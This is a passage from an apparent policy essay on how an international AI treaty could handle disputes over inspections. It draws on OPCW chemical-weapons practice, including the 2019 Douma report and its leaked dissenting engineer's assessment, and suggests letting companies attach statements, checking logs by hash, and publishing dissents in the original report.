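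If the inspected state disagrees with the findings, it can send the Director-General its own assessment, which goes to all members. The requesting state can do the same. The Executive Council then considers whether anyone broke the convention and whether the request was an abuse. The company has no right to submit an assessment and depends on its government to speak for it. An AI treaty could let the company attach a statement, because a mistaken report might harm the company far more than the government.

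Disputes over evidence should be easier to settle in AI inspections than in chemical ones. The inspectors and the inspected state can hold identical copies of a log and confirm the match by comparing hashes, whereas two halves of a soil sample always differ slightly. Experts chosen by the state could then repeat the whole analysis and show exactly where they thought the inspectors had gone wrong.

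Inspectors may also disagree with each other. In March 2019 an OPCW mission reported that chlorine had probably been used as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma. The report left out an assessment by an OPCW engineer, who thought the gas cylinders had probably been placed by hand. The assessment leaked in May, and Russia used it to attack the whole report. In 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders, but by then the argument over the missing assessment had lasted nearly four years. An AI inspectorate could avoid such a dispute by publishing the dissenting view in the original report, with the majority's response.
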